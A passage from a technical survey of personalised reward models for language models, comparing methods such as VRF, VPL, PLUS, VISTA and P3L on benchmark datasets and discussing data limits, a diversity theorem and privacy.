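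A user whose preferences are much more uncertain could get the same weights. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.45, both distances grow by the same amount, and the weights stay at 92% and 8%. The user's spread affects the weights only when the types have different spreads, in which case greater uncertainty shifts weight towards the broader types. A Bayesian calculation would instead bring the weights closer together as the evidence got weaker.

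### A loss that discounts uncertain rewards

The types may disagree about a pair of responses. Suppose the first type's basis reward favours A by 4, while the second type's favours B by 2. For a user with equal weights, the average gap is 1 in favour of A, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a probability of 73%. VRF also calculates the weighted variance of the two gaps, here 9, and uses it to shrink the average:

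P(A over B) = σ(average gap / √(1 + 0.39 × variance))

This lowers the probability to 62%. For the user with weights of 92% and 8%, the average gap is 3.5 and the variance 2.7, so the probability only falls from 97% to 92%. (The factor 0.39 is π/8, from a standard approximation to the average of a logistic function over a Gaussian.) If one type has all the weight, the variance is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When the variance is very large, the pair has almost no effect on training.

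The discount never changes which response has the higher reward for a given set of weights, so it can improve accuracy only by changing what the basis rewards and the encoder learn.

Whether the discount is right also depends on what a blend means. Equal weights could mean that a user is entirely one type or the other, with equal probability. The chance of choosing A would then be the average of 98% and 12%, or 55%, so VRF should discount even more than it does. Or the user might want a mixture of the two, in which case the gap is 1, with no uncertainty, and the undiscounted 73% is correct. VRF treats both users the same way, and would keep discounting the second user's rewards even after a thousand consistent answers.

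### A prior with one peak for each type

Like VPL, VRF penalises user distributions that differ from a prior, but its prior is an equal mixture of the K types instead of a single bell curve. Under VPL's prior, if a user's distribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension that the encoder uses, the penalty is 0.82 nats per dimension used, or 52 nats for all 64. Under the mixture, the penalty for a user whose distribution matches one of the types is at most ln K regardless of the number of dimensions, because the mixture's density is everywhere at least 1/K of that type's density. For eight types, this limit is 2.1 nats.

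Koo and colleagues also use a mixture prior, but in VRF the peaks of the mixture are the learned types, so the penalty pulls users towards preferences that the model has a basis reward for. Another penalty keeps the types a minimum distance apart.

This should make posterior collapse harder, since the encoder outputs a single bell curve and can't match a prior with several separate peaks. The encoder could still put every user near the same type. Lee and colleagues report that PRISM users were spread across all of the types, and that new users and training users were distributed similarly, which is evidence against this.

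Lee and colleagues estimate the prior penalty from five random draws and set β to 0.001.

### VRF against the other methods

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. PersonalLLM has 1,000 simulated users for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. TL;DR contains human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 annotators for training and 20 new ones. PRISM, with its conversations about values and controversies, provided 623 people for each purpose. All the methods used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each reward model predicted correctly, averaged over five runs. The first number covers training users and new users equally, and the second covers new users only:

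| Method | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 90.4 / 90.5 | 91.1 / 91.0 | 94.7 / 94.6 | 60.9 / 60.4 | 60.1 / 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.6 / 86.9 | 87.3 / 87.4 | 91.6 / 91.5 | 57.7 / 56.7 | 59.2 / 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.0 / 89.3 | 89.2 / 89.2 | 92.9 / 92.8 | 61.2 / 60.6 | 60.8 / 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 / 88.6 | 89.2 / 88.7 | 92.6 / 92.5 | 61.7 / 61.0 | 60.0 / 59.7 |
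| VRF | 95.3 / 95.1 | 95.1 / 94.7 | 96.6 / 96.4 | 62.9 / 62.4 | 61.8 / 61.6 |

The TL;DR figures are for 150 training comparisons per annotator. On PersonalLLM, PReF had the largest gap between familiar users (94.4% at the lowest α) and new users (81.1% at the same α).

VPL did worse than the non-personalised BT model on all three datasets. On PersonalLLM, so did every other personalised method except VRF.

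VRF's largest gain is also on PersonalLLM, where it made about half as many errors as BT at the lowest α. But these simulated users suit reward factorization unusually well, because each user's reward is a randomly weighted sum of scores from the same ten existing reward models. A lower α concentrates the weights, so at 0.001 nearly every user follows just one of the ten, which should also be the easiest case for a model with distinct types. The result shows that VRF can recover this shared structure when it exists, but not that human preferences have it.

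On human choices, VRF beat BT by 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.7 on PRISM. Its lead over the next-best method was 1.0 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR, where the standard deviation across VRF's runs was about as large. With only one comparison from each new PRISM user, the lead over PAL grew to 1.9 points, which fits VRF's aim of helping users with little data.

Leads this small can depend on tuning. Lee and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, following the original protocols, and searched over learning rates, numbers of types and other settings for VRF. When they trained VRF with low-rank adaptation instead of updating all of the small model's weights, its PRISM accuracy fell to 60.9%, almost the same as PAL's score in the main comparison. With a model 13 times larger, also trained with low-rank adaptation, VRF reached 61.6%.

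### How much the mixture prior contributes

Lee and colleagues removed or replaced one part of VRF at a time:

| Version | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Single-Gaussian prior | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| No prior penalty | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| No penalty for similar types | 91.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
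| Plain average instead of product | 94.9 | 62.2 | 61.1 |

With a single Gaussian prior like VPL's, VRF's advantage over BT shrinks to 0.2 points on TL;DR and 0.1 on PRISM. On PersonalLLM and PRISM, this prior does worse than no prior penalty, which fits the idea that it pulls users away from the types they belong to.

But other changes also contribute to VRF's gains, and removing several of them hurts performance as much as removing the mixture prior, or more. On PRISM, removing either the discounted loss or the penalty that keeps types apart made VRF perform worse than BT. The precision-weighted product matters least, adding between 0.4 and 0.7 points over a plain average. A more direct test of the prior would use it in VPL and change nothing else.

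### Are the probabilities any better?

A reward model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it predicts a choice with 70% probability. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. Log loss, the −log σ loss from training, is also lower when a model distinguishes easy choices from hard ones. A model that always predicted 50% would have a log loss of 0.693.

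| Dataset | Calibration error, BT | Calibration error, VRF | Log loss, BT | Log loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 13.5% | 7.6% | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.728 | 0.720 |

The PRISM result is the most convincing because the calibration error fell by two thirds, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. On TL;DR, BT's probabilities were worse than predicting 50% every time. VRF's probabilities were also worse than that when each training annotator supplied 150 comparisons, and its calibration error in that setting was slightly higher than BT's.

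Lee and colleagues compared VRF's calibration only with BT's. They didn't test a simpler fix for an overconfident reward model, which is to divide all of its rewards by one constant chosen on held-out data. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement depends on VRF's types and how much would come from making every prediction less confident.

Another experiment tested whether the rewards helped to choose better responses for PRISM users. GPT-5 mini wrote eight candidate answers to each question, each method picked one, and GPT-5.1 used a profile of the user to compare that pick with BT's. VRF had the highest win rate in every group of users. However, the candidates followed styles taken from the types that VRF had learned, which may have favored VRF, and no actual users judged the answers.

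### The time it takes to add a user

VRF and VPL calculate a new user's representation in one pass through a small network, while PAL, LoRe and PReF run an optimiser for each user. Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per user for VPL, 0.6 for VRF and between 83 and 114 for the other three. These times exclude running the language model over the user's comparisons. At these speeds, adapting to a million users one after another would take 10 minutes with VRF and more than 30 hours with the slowest method.

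A single user would hardly notice a tenth of a second, and a company with a million users could spread the work over many machines. The saving matters more if the system updates everyone's weights often.

Fitting the weights has an advantage when a user answers many questions, because the optimiser can keep adjusting the weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test with simulated users, VPL scored 78% after five answers from a new user and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's latent vector hardly changed as they added examples. On PRISM, VRF's encoder was the most accurate method at every number of comparisons Lee and colleagues tried, but they tried no more than nine.

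### Other laboratories get a different order

VRF's results conflict with earlier and later experiments on the same datasets. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, propose a method that also learns from responses nobody has labelled, and they ran several of the same baselines. The table gives accuracy for new users, with PersonalLLM at α = 0.1 and TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training annotator:

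| Dataset | Experiment | BT | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 93.1 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 94.6 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| PersonalLLM | Xu and colleagues | 89.0 | 89.8 | 94.0 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| TL;DR | Xu and colleagues | 65.2 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
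| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 58.8 | 59.7 |

LoRe beats BT on PersonalLLM by 3 to 5 points in Bose and colleagues' and Xu and colleagues' experiments, but loses by 2 points in Lee and colleagues'. The difference is probably due partly to the underlying model. The first two groups trained LoRe on frozen embeddings from a large reward model, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model that had not been trained to judge responses. VRF therefore beat LoRe in a setup where LoRe performs below its best.

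The PRISM results are further apart. LoRe's developers reported a 10-point lead over BT, although they had fewer than four comparisons from each new user. Lee and colleagues had more than twice as many and found no lead. The two groups prepared the data separately, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gain that large shouldn't disappear when the language model changes.

VPL trails BT in seven of the eight rows. Xu and colleagues' results make VPL look weaker than it is, because they ran it on GPT-2, as in its published code, while BT and LoRe used embeddings from a much newer model. Bose and colleagues gave every method the same embeddings, and VPL stayed within three points of BT. With 100 comparisons per training annotator on TL;DR, it was two points ahead. The order of PAL and VPL also varies between studies. Lee and colleagues found PAL ahead on every dataset, but in Shenfeld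 and colleagues' test PAL scored only 61% after 20 answers, against VPL's 80%. Lee and colleagues' ranking of these methods is therefore not settled, and none of the other groups tested VRF.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies such conflicts theoretically, asking when shared basis rewards can be learned efficiently. This requires users' weights to vary in every direction that could change which response is best for someone. For example, if everyone in the training data cares about detail and humour in the same proportion, their choices reveal only the combined score, and the model can't learn what to offer a user who wants detail without the jokes. Kang proves that when users vary enough, a simple learner's total loss from imperfect choices stays bounded however long it runs, but when they don't, the loss keeps growing for every learner in a broad class.

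The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared scales and that each user's favourite response is clearly better than the next best. PersonalLLM satisfies the first assumption and has users spread over ten reward models. TL;DR has 20 training annotators, all judging summaries, who may not differ in enough ways for any of these methods to find eight distinct types.

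## Tests on the preferences of real people

Simulated users consistently follow the preferences a researcher programmed into them, whereas real people contradict themselves, answer few questions, and may agree with each other more often than simulated users do. VRF beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry (BT) reward model by about five points on its most favourable simulated dataset, but by less than two on PRISM, where the users were real.

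### What PRISM's participants did

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants came from 75 countries, though the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The study took participants 70 minutes on average.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Each then had about six conversations with chatbots, writing their own prompts: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't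 see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two responses to each later message.

A typical participant supplied about 50 comparisons. Each of their six conversations gave six pairs from the four rated responses to the opening message, plus one pair from each later turn, and the average conversation had 3.4 turns. These comparisons give less information than 50 separate choices would, because the six pairs from each opening message come from one ranking and the whole set covers only six conversations. Someone's ratings of answers about immigration may reveal little about how they like a recipe written.

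Kirk and colleagues found real disagreement. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists, and preferences differed even when the prompt was the same. In the US sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others picked at random. This second result is weaker evidence of disagreement, because people with identical tastes would also choose different models if the best one varied from prompt to prompt.

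The researchers told the models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. This removed a common source of disagreement. Length was the most common one in the chat data that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### VPL against written personas

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested VPL on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They dropped users with fewer than five comparisons, then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that left little room for taste, such as requests to sort numbers. Finally, they ran five language models as judges and removed the pairs of answers on which all five agreed.

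| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Users left after filtering | 131 | 723 |
| Comparisons left | 1,338 | 16,705 |
| Median comparisons per user | 7 | 22 |
| Users for training | 23 | 280 |
| Users for testing | 89 | 378 |

The last filter may have removed some of the most useful data. If all five judges expected a user to choose one answer and the user chose the other, the user might have made a mistake, or might have an unusual taste that a personalised model ought to learn.

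Ryan and colleagues trained VPL with Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying context sets of 5, 10 and 15 comparisons. They kept the KL penalty and, when testing, used the mean of z instead of a random draw. For each test user, VPL used the earlier comparisons as context to predict the last 30%, which was about two comparisons for a typical Chatbot Arena user.

The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, describes each user in words. A language model guesses which response the user chose and explains why, and the system keeps only the explanations that led to correct guesses. The system makes ten attempts and picks the one that best predicts held-back choices by the same user. The language model then turns the explanations into a persona, which goes into the prompt of a language model acting as a judge, together with a few of the user's past choices.

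The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly, with 95% confidence intervals. GPO, or group preference optimisation, trains a small network to predict a user's next choices from embeddings of earlier ones.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 54.2 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 51.7 ± 1.3 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
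| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 ± 4.1 | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 1.3 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 53.9 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 55.3 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 5.6 | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 56.8 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.3 ± 1.8 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| BT | 69.0 ± 5.3 | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| BT with SynthesizeMe | 66.6 ± 5.5 | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 61.2 ± 1.7 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

On Chatbot Arena, the intervals are mostly too wide to rank the personalised methods, and VPL's score with the 8B model is consistent with guessing. On PRISM, VPL did better than GPO and PAL, and beat SynthesizeMe, which gives a judge a written persona of the user, by three to six points. But SynthesizeMe did better with a larger judge. With Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 57.0% on PRISM, close to VPL's score with the smaller models. The same judge scored 57.8% when given examples of the user's past choices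 and no persona, so the persona added nothing there.

BT beat VPL by 3 to 13 points, but this comparison is unfair to VPL. BT doesn't need a context set, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered data, which had about 43,500 training examples for PRISM and 23,000 for Chatbot Arena. VPL had data from only 23 Chatbot Arena users to learn how those users differ.

A fairer test of personalisation is to add personas to the BT model. Across three model sizes, with and without the examples, this changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. VPL's 58% on PRISM doesn't show that it learned about individuals either, because a fine-tuned reward model can beat chance without any information about the user.

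The personas were also fairly generic. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI system, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Personas from the 70B model matched their own user 56% of the time and a random user about 47% of the time.

### Training a model to write the summary

Two of VPL's developers, Wan and Jaques, have also worked on a method that replaces the vector z with text. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called PLUS (preference learning using summarization). A language model with 3 billion parameters writes a short summary of the user from their past conversations, and the reward model reads the summary along with each response.

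SynthesizeMe writes its personas with an existing language model, but PLUS trains the summariser, because an untrained one may leave out the preferences that the reward model needs. The project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, gives the example of a user who likes either cats or dogs. An untrained summariser may describe other things about the user and omit this preference.

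Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs, each with some of the same user's past conversations.
2. Have the summariser write a summary of each user.
3. Have the reward model score both responses in the light of the summary.
4. Give the summariser a reward of log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), and adjust it so that summaries with high rewards become more likely.
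5. Train the reward model on the same summaries with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The summariser's reward is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, so both models learn to predict the user's choices.

VPL doesn't need reinforcement learning to train its encoder, because z can change by small amounts. PLUS uses summaries made of words, which can't change that gradually, so it has to try whole summaries and see which ones work. Which summaries work also changes as the reward model learns. Nam and colleagues therefore use proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the summariser.

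PLUS reportedly improved on BT's accuracy by 11% to 77%. These must be relative improvements, since a gain of 77 percentage points would require BT's accuracy to be 23% or lower. For example, an 11% relative improvement on a score of 50% is 5.5 percentage points.

They also ran VPL, using Poddar and colleagues' code. They report a 25% improvement on new users and topics over the best existing personalised reward model. In one test, they train the models on people who prefer cats or dogs, then introduce users who prefer rabbits or birds. Text probably has an advantage here because a language model has already learned what "likes rabbits" means, while VPL's encoder hasn't been trained to give rabbit lovers their own region of z.

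Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants and gave its summaries to GPT-4o. Responses written with a summary beat GPT-4o's default responses in 72% of comparisons. The default responses use no information about the user, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from describing the right person. Responses written with other users' summaries would be a better comparison, especially since SynthesizeMe's personas matched strangers almost as often as their own users.

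A text summary has practical advantages even when it predicts no better than a vector. Users can read and correct it, and a developer can give it to a different language model without retraining anything. PLUS can also learn from ordinary conversations, whereas VPL needs a set of labelled choices.

But a single summary doesn't provide a measure of uncertainty like the spread of z, which VPL uses to choose its questions. The reward model also has to process the extra text every time. And because the summariser is rewarded only for prediction, a false statement about a user gets the same reward as a true one if it predicts their choices equally well.

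### Inferring values from survey answers

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) return to using a hidden vector, partly because language models often fail to act on a written profile. They infer the vector from survey answers instead of choices between chatbot responses, reasoning that people's values stay fairly stable across tasks.

The main dataset is the World Values Survey, with 5,652 people in the US and the UK who answered about 130 questions each. A second dataset, PrimeX, has 858 Americans who answered about 46 questions on subjects such as medicine, science and whether the world is a safe place. The researchers rewrote each question as a choice between first-person statements, for example that religion is or is not important in the person's life.

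The encoder works much like VPL's and outputs a mean and a spread for a z of 32 numbers. Training also uses SPL's imaginary user, who gives the opposite answers. Still, 6 of 15 trial runs with different settings ended with the kind of loss a collapsed encoder produces.

VISTA then refines z for each person. An encoder trained on thousands of people may place a particular person slightly wrongly, so the system takes the encoder's mean, μ₀, as a starting point and runs 100 optimisation steps to find the μ that minimises

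loss on this person's own answers + (λ/2) × (distance from μ₀)²

Suppose the encoder puts someone at 0.4 on one dimension, but their answers fit best at 1.4. If the two terms have equal influence, the refined value is 0.9. This refinement combines VPL's encoder with the per-user fitting in LoRe and PReF, and the penalty keeps a few odd answers from moving the estimate too far. The reported results don't separate the effect of this refinement from that of the imaginary user.

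To find out whether the model really uses z, Xu and colleagues shuffled the users, so that the model had to predict each person's answers from somebody else's z. They also tried an average profile. The table gives accuracy on answers that the encoder had not seen. For PrimeX, the models predicted people's opinions from 18 answers about their general view of the world:

| Dataset | Method | Own profile | Average profile | Another person's profile |
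|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | VISTA | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| World Values Survey | PAL | 78.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| World Values Survey | LoRe | 75.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| PrimeX | VISTA | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| PrimeX | PAL | 63.1 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| PrimeX | LoRe | 62.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA was 8.7 points more accurate with a person's own profile than with another person's (95% interval 8.3 to 9.2), so it was clearly using z. The 6.2-point gain over the average profile is a better measure of how much personalisation helps, because another person's profile can be misleading, and a developer who knew nothing about someone would use the average instead.

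This is good evidence that a method derived from VPL can learn something useful about real people, at least when each person has answered about 130 questions on divisive subjects. On PrimeX, the gain over the average profile was only 1.8 points.

VISTA uses z to steer what a language model writes. A small network turns z into a vector, and VISTA adds this vector to the model's internal activations without changing the model's weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then predicted 64.9% of people's World Values Survey answers correctly, compared with 63.3% with the average profile and 62.3% with all of a person's known answers in the prompt.

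Steering beat the prompt but failed to use most of the information in z. On the same answers, the value model scored 78.9% without a language model. Even giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 73%, well above the steered model.

On PrimeX, steering also raised accuracy by 11 points where someone held the minority view and lowered it by 4 points where they held the majority view.

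In a test of free writing, the language model wrote opinions for 686 PrimeX participants, and another model judged which side each text took. Using a person's own profile instead of the average one raised agreement with their survey answers by 1.2 points. When the prompt instead included a written profile of someone's beliefs about the world, the model repeated those beliefs in 78% of its texts, whatever the topic, compared with under 1% with VISTA.

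VPL gives every new user the same short list of questions, while VISTA uses each answer to choose the next question and stops when no remaining question is likely to help much. On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8 of the 131 questions and got 94% of the gain from a person's full set of answers. On PrimeX, it asked a quarter of the available questions and got 62.5% of the gain.

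### How varied the training users must be

Kang's theorem on reward factorisation asks whether the training users are varied enough to reveal mistakes in the scales they share. Suppose there are two scales, detail and humour, and a model scores one response 2 too high for detail and 1 too low for humour. For a user with weights of 1 and 2, the mistakes cancel out:

1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0

If every user has those weights, nobody's choices will reveal the problem. For a user with weights of 2 and 1, the response's reward is 3 too high, so that user's choices would reveal the problem.

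In symbols, let w be a user's list of weights and g the list of errors in the scales. The error in that user's reward is w·g, which means multiplying each weight by the matching error and adding the results. Kang collects the users' weights in a matrix, G, the average of wwᵀ over all users. Then

gᵀGg = average over users of (w·g)²

This is zero if everyone has weights of 1 and 2. If half of the users have weights of 2 and 1 instead, it is (0 + 9)/2, or 4.5. A simple condition that guarantees enough diversity is

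gᵀGg > 0 for every g other than zero

This requires at least as many users as scales, and their weights must differ in that many independent directions.

The theorem itself needs only a weaker condition, because some errors never change which response comes out on top. It considers alternative models whose user weights are within a distance r of the true ones, but whose recommendations cost users at least ε on average. Among these, it takes the one with the smallest average gᵀGg over prompts and responses. The condition is

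lim inf, as r shrinks to 0, of the smallest average gᵀGg > 0

The condition is that any model that has the users' weights almost right but recommends worse responses must give some users noticeably wrong rewards. If this condition fails, then by the theorem, total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of staying bounded. The experiments use only simulated users.

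Applying the theorem to real people is a problem because it assumes that the model is evaluated on the same fixed set of users who supplied the labels. An error that cancels out for all of those users does not harm them, and would matter only to a new user with different weights.

The theorem's other assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition. They require each user's favourite response to beat the runner-up by a fixed margin, so two models that give these users almost identical rewards must also recommend the same responses. Kang's result for data collected in advance doesn't involve diversity. Variety among training users probably matters for serving new ones, but the theorem doesn't show how much variety PRISM would need.

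### Why the gains are small

Kang also cites a study by Rezk and colleagues (2025), in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones. Results like these could have several explanations.

Too little data about each person may limit accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison from a user, up to 15, the most that Ryan and colleagues tried. On PRISM, extra comparisons didn't help in the same way. The researchers suspect this is because those comparisons came from longer conversations about the same subjects.

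The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, and how informative each answer is probably matters more. In the TL;DR experiments, VRF led BT by only two points even though each training annotator supplied 150 comparisons, whereas VISTA needed only eight well-chosen answers on the World Values Survey.

Blair et al. (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to learn more from each example. A language model guided 30 participants through conversations in which they criticised an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted. A second language model then used these conversations to judge new behaviour, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version without this reflection.

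Many comparisons in these datasets have little to do with taste, so they show too little real disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives a PRISM example in which a participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier, and GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, as nearly anyone would. A GPT-4o-mini filter for such comparisons removed about half of those it checked from PRISM and 61% of those from Chatbot Arena, although it was only about 83% accurate.

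On the World Values Survey, VISTA's gain over the average profile was much larger where people disagreed more. It was 12 points on the 46% of answers that divided people most and about 1 point on the rest.

Even so, adding personas to BT made no clear difference on Ryan and colleagues' filtered data, where the share of contested comparisons should have been much higher. This may be partly because people choose inconsistently. Xu and colleagues also tested VISTA on a simulated food dataset in which users choose so inconsistently that a model with perfect knowledge of their tastes could predict only 66% of their choices. PRISM's participants weren't asked to rate the same responses twice, so the highest accuracy a model could reach on that dataset is unknown. If it is also near 66%, any personalised method could improve very little on BT's 62–64%.

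Some of the disappointing results probably come from poor training or tuning. LoRe's accuracy on PRISM was 71% in one laboratory and 60% in another, and VPL can stop using z.

VISTA, PAL and LoRe represent people quite differently, but all three gained 5 to 6 points over an average profile on the World Values Survey and 1 to 2 on PrimeX. This suggests that the data limits these methods more than the choice of representation does. The methods look weaker when a language model has to act on the profile, since VISTA's gain on the World Values Survey then fell from 6.2 points to 1.6.

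## What personalised rewards cost in data, privacy and safety

A reward model that adapts to individuals needs more information about them than an ordinary one. VPL can learn what kinds of people exist only if the developer knows which labels came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues note that this is easy to record when annotators answer questions in batches, but some datasets don't include it. VPL doesn't need anyone's name, though a long record of one person's choices can be revealing even without one.

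### Learning from labels without identities

Kalra and colleagues try to do without the link. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. They apply it to recordings of simulated cars and robots:

1. Train an encoder to turn each recording into a list of numbers. The system hides different parts of the same recording and adjusts the encoder until both versions get similar numbers, while other recordings get different ones. This step uses no preference labels.
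2. For every label, subtract the rejected recording's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Run PCA on these differences and keep the 2 to 10 directions that vary most.
4. Ask a new user to compare some recordings, and weight each direction by how well it predicts the user's choices.

The weighted directions give the user's reward, and the developer then trains a policy on it.

Suppose PCA finds two directions on a simulated motorway, one for speed and one for lane. P3L keeps both ends of each, giving four candidates: faster, slower, further right and further left. A new user always picks the faster of two cars that differ by 2 in speed and drive in the same lane. "Faster" gives each choice a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, "slower" gives 0.12, and the two lane candidates give 0.5 each. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.25. The two lane candidates are opposites with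 equal weights, so they cancel out and leave a reward for speed alone.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that anonymous labels can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, because P3L makes very little use of the training labels. Reversing a label changes a difference from d to −d, but PCA works with squares and products of the numbers in d, which stay the same when every sign changes. The labels affect PCA only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first.

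For example, suppose half the comparisons are between cars that differ by 2 in speed, and the other half are between cars that differ by 1 in lane position. If people split evenly on both, the variance is 0.5 × 2² = 2 for speed and 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 for lane position. If everyone prefers the faster car, the average speed difference becomes 1 and the speed variance falls to 2 − 1² = 1. This is still larger than 0.5, so speed remains the main direction even though nobody disagrees about it.

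P3L therefore mostly learns differences between recordings rather than between people. It learns what a particular user wants from that user's own answers, which the system does know come from one person.

Kalra and colleagues also tested a version with identities. It trains the encoder to give similar numbers to recordings that the same person chose, and different numbers to recordings that different people chose. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly. Every simulated user cared about a single objective, such as speed on the motorway or opening the microwave in the kitchen:

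| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 3 users | 70.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Reaching for a goal, 4 users | 54.7 | 52.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Humanoid, 5 users | 76.3 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Kitchen, 2 users | 50.0 | 50.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Kitchen, 3 users | 53.2 | 51.4 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| Kitchen, 4 users | 55.3 | 51.7 | 72.2 | 78.4 |

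The difference between P3L's two versions, which ranges from nothing to about 10 points, is the better measure of how much identities help. The anonymous version also beat VPL on every task, even though VPL knew which labels came from the same person. This is weaker evidence, because VPL did worse than a single reward on five of the six tasks. On the humanoid task, VPL's encoder failed with larger context sets, so Kalra and colleagues reduced the set to one comparison, which leaves VPL little to learn from.

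Identities mattered far more once a robot had to act on the reward. In the kitchen with four users, the anonymous version's accuracy was only 6 points lower, but its robot did what the user wanted in 5% of attempts, compared with 66% for the version with identities. With three users, the anonymous version's robot opened the microwave in 70% of attempts for the user who wanted that, moved the kettle in 3% for the second user, and never operated the light switch for the third. Training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, so the policy can end up exploiting errors in the reward model that a test on recorded behaviour misses.

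P3L handled unfamiliar kinds of user. Kalra and colleagues left one user out of training, then gave the system 30 of that user's comparisons. The anonymous version correctly predicted 94% of the user's further choices on the reaching task and 78% on the motorway task. This makes sense if the directions describe the recordings, because the system can then capture a new user's taste as long as the recordings vary in the way that user cares about.

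However, the method needs many answers from each new user. In the main tests, new users answered from 15 comparisons in the simplest kitchen to 250 on the humanoid task. A typical PRISM participant supplied about 50. On the reaching task, accuracy stayed around 90% with fewer answers.

Each new user also needs their own trained policy, whereas VPL trains one policy for everybody. Kalra and colleagues report that the anonymous version trained in 14 seconds on the humanoid task, compared with five hours for VPL. The 14 seconds can't include training the policy, which took ten million simulated steps.

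All of these tests used simulated control tasks. P3L builds on an earlier method that applied PCA to embeddings from language models, but that method was tested mainly on how well its rewards predicted choices. It is still unclear whether anonymous labels are enough to train a chatbot that serves different users well.

### What leaves the device in federated learning

Removing identities from the training data doesn't protect the people who use the finished system, because the system needs a profile of each user to adapt to them. A latent vector that predicts which answers about religion or immigration someone will like is sensitive information, even though a person couldn't interpret its numbers.

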